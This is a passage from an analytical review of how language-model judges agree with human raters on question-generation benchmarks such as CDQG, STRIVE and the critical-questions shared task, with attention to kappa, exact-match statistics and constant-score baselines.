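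This may have happened in CDQG. Javaji and Zhu wrote in 2024 that the human sample included "all three variations", which probably means the original sets and the sets with two and four altered questions. The published version also reports human averages for all three. If the kappas cover all three too, much of the agreement may come from sets that GPT-4 had spoiled. Separate kappas for the unaltered sets would show how well the judge and the human raters agree on those.

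Those kappas would probably be lower, and not only because of the judge's errors. If nearly all the ordinary sets deserve a 4 or a 5, there is little real variation for the judge and the human raters to agree about. But the benchmark ranks models on these sets, so agreement on them matters most.

Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, tested a judge on ordinary questions of a related kind. A small Llama model wrote eight critical questions about each text from a political debate, and Google's Gemma 2 picked the three it judged most useful. Of the questions Gemma picked, 59.3% were useful, compared with 55.9% for random selection and 93.5% for perfect selection. Gemma therefore achieved about a tenth of the possible improvement over random selection.

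Even that small gain may not reflect better judgement. A question counted as useful only if it closely resembled a reference question that people had labelled useful. Of Gemma's choices, 22.5% resembled no reference question, compared with 25.7% of random choices. Among the rest, about 77% of Gemma's choices counted as useful, compared with about 75% of random ones. So Gemma may mainly have picked more conventional questions, which its prompt encouraged by telling it that redundant questions must be important. A stronger judge might do better, but even Gemma would have scored well on a test with planted nonsense.

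### When a constant score matches the experts

Exact agreement can also mislead when nearly all the items are good. *STRIVE* (Deroy and Maity, 2025) had language models score textbook questions from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The simple version used a single prompt. In the STRIVE version, a model listed ten sets of strengths and flaws for a question, chose the best set, and scored the question. A second module then repeated the process with the first one's feedback, and the two alternated until their scores matched for two rounds in a row.

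Deroy and Maity compared the results with scores from 16 experienced educators. The figures below are all for GPT-4. The exact matches cover 200 questions, and the correlations cover the full datasets, EduProbe (school subjects such as history and geography) and SciQ (science).

| Criterion | Exact matches, single prompt | Exact matches, STRIVE | Correlation, STRIVE (EduProbe / SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
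| Grammaticality | 60.5% | 74.5% | 0.44 / 0.61 |
| Appropriateness | 45.0% | 71.0% | 0.62 / 0.56 |
| Relevance | 40.5% | 63.0% | 0.42 / 0.47 |
| Novelty | 50.5% | 61.0% | 0.63 / 0.51 |
| Complexity | 48.0% | 68.5% | 0.56 / 0.45 |

Grammaticality has the most exact matches, but the experts' average grammaticality score was 4.86 on EduProbe and 4.84 on SciQ. If the experts gave whole-number scores, at least 84% of those scores were 5s. A program that gave every question a 5 would then have matched the experts more often than STRIVE did, if the 200 questions were typical. The same is true of appropriateness, where always giving a 5 would have matched the experts at least 80% of the time.

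A constant score can't produce a correlation with human ratings, so the correlations are better evidence. STRIVE raised all of them. For relevance, the correlation was 0.26 on EduProbe and 0.28 on SciQ with the single prompt, and it stayed below 0.5 on both even with STRIVE. The questions were all ordinary ones, with no deliberate nonsense that the judge and the human raters could easily agree on.

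### Are narrow labels easier to validate?

An overall quality score combines many judgements, which people may weigh differently from the judge. A narrower label leaves less room for such differences. In their study of curious questions, Borah and colleagues had GPT-5-mini decide whether a piece of text was really a question from the assistant to the user, and whether it was curiosity-oriented rather than generic. Human annotators answered the same two questions with yes, no or unclear. Kappa between the annotators and the judge was 0.80 for the first label and 0.82 for the second, much higher than in CDQG.

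There are other possible reasons besides narrowness. People and the judge worked from similar definitions, unlike in CDQG. The sample also included some easy cases, such as quiz items inside generated text, which can raise kappa in the same way as planted nonsense. People agreed with the judge about curiosity on 92% of items and with one another on only 80%, but the second figure comes from 20 shared items, so the difference may be due to chance.

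Even a short list of labels can require a broad and difficult judgement. The critical-questions benchmark by Calvo Figueras and Agerri used only three: useful, unhelpful and invalid. To call a question useful, an annotator had to predict whether its answer could undermine an argument. The annotators were journalists and fact-checkers who had to give a reason whenever they rejected a question. After three rounds of work on the guidelines, their kappa with each other was 0.54. When language models applied the labels directly, their kappa with human judgements never exceeded 0.1. Reducing the labels to two, adding examples and fine-tuning the models barely helped.

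The models did better at a different task. For each new question, Calvo Figueras and Agerri had them look for a reference question that asked for the same information, then gave the new question the reference question's human label. Kappa with people who did the same matching was 0.57 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.45 for Gemma 2, and 0.40 for a program that measured text similarity.

But it is easier to agree on whether two questions match than on whether a question is useful. About 35% of the new questions had no match among the references, and Claude's kappa with people who labelled every question was only 0.28. Adding 1,326 more labelled questions to the references raised this to 0.41, while text similarity reached 0.48. Calvo Figueras and Agerri still concluded that Claude was the most reliable method, although it came second on this comparison, which is the closest to measuring actual usefulness.

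Matching also penalises questions that nobody has asked before, which a benchmark of curiosity needs to count. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 13 teams submitted three questions for each of 34 texts. When scored by text similarity, COGNAC came first with 61.8% useful questions, and ELLIS Alicante, the team of Favero and colleagues, had 50.0%. People then labelled the questions that had no match. COGNAC rose to 62.7%, but ELLIS Alicante rose to 67.6% and won, because 18 of its 102 questions were useful but unlike any reference.

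Even a checklist doesn't guarantee high agreement. Javaji and Zhu had three students classify CDQG's statements as basic, intermediate or advanced. The students followed rules, for example that a statement with a formula is at least intermediate. Their kappas with the dataset's own labels were 0.695, 0.712 and 0.511. Each student classified different statements, so the average, 0.639, measures agreement with the dataset and not among the students, though Javaji and Zhu call it inter-annotator agreement.

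Narrow labels seem easier to validate when they describe something visible in the text and everyone uses the same definition, but they may leave out quality. Borah and colleagues also asked people whether curiosity-oriented questions were useful. To count as useful, a question had to make them curious, a follow-up had to be appropriate, and it could not feel like a burden. Of 93 questions, 18 were clearly useful, 39 were clearly not, and 36 had no clear verdict, though some of those 36 may just have had too few votes.

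For CDQG, people and judges could both label whether each question would fit another statement on the same topic equally well. This label would address the doubt about Phi-2, and it is probably easier to agree on than a relevance score from 1 to 5. A question about the word "aluminosilicate" would pass this test, but people would still have to decide whether it was worth asking.
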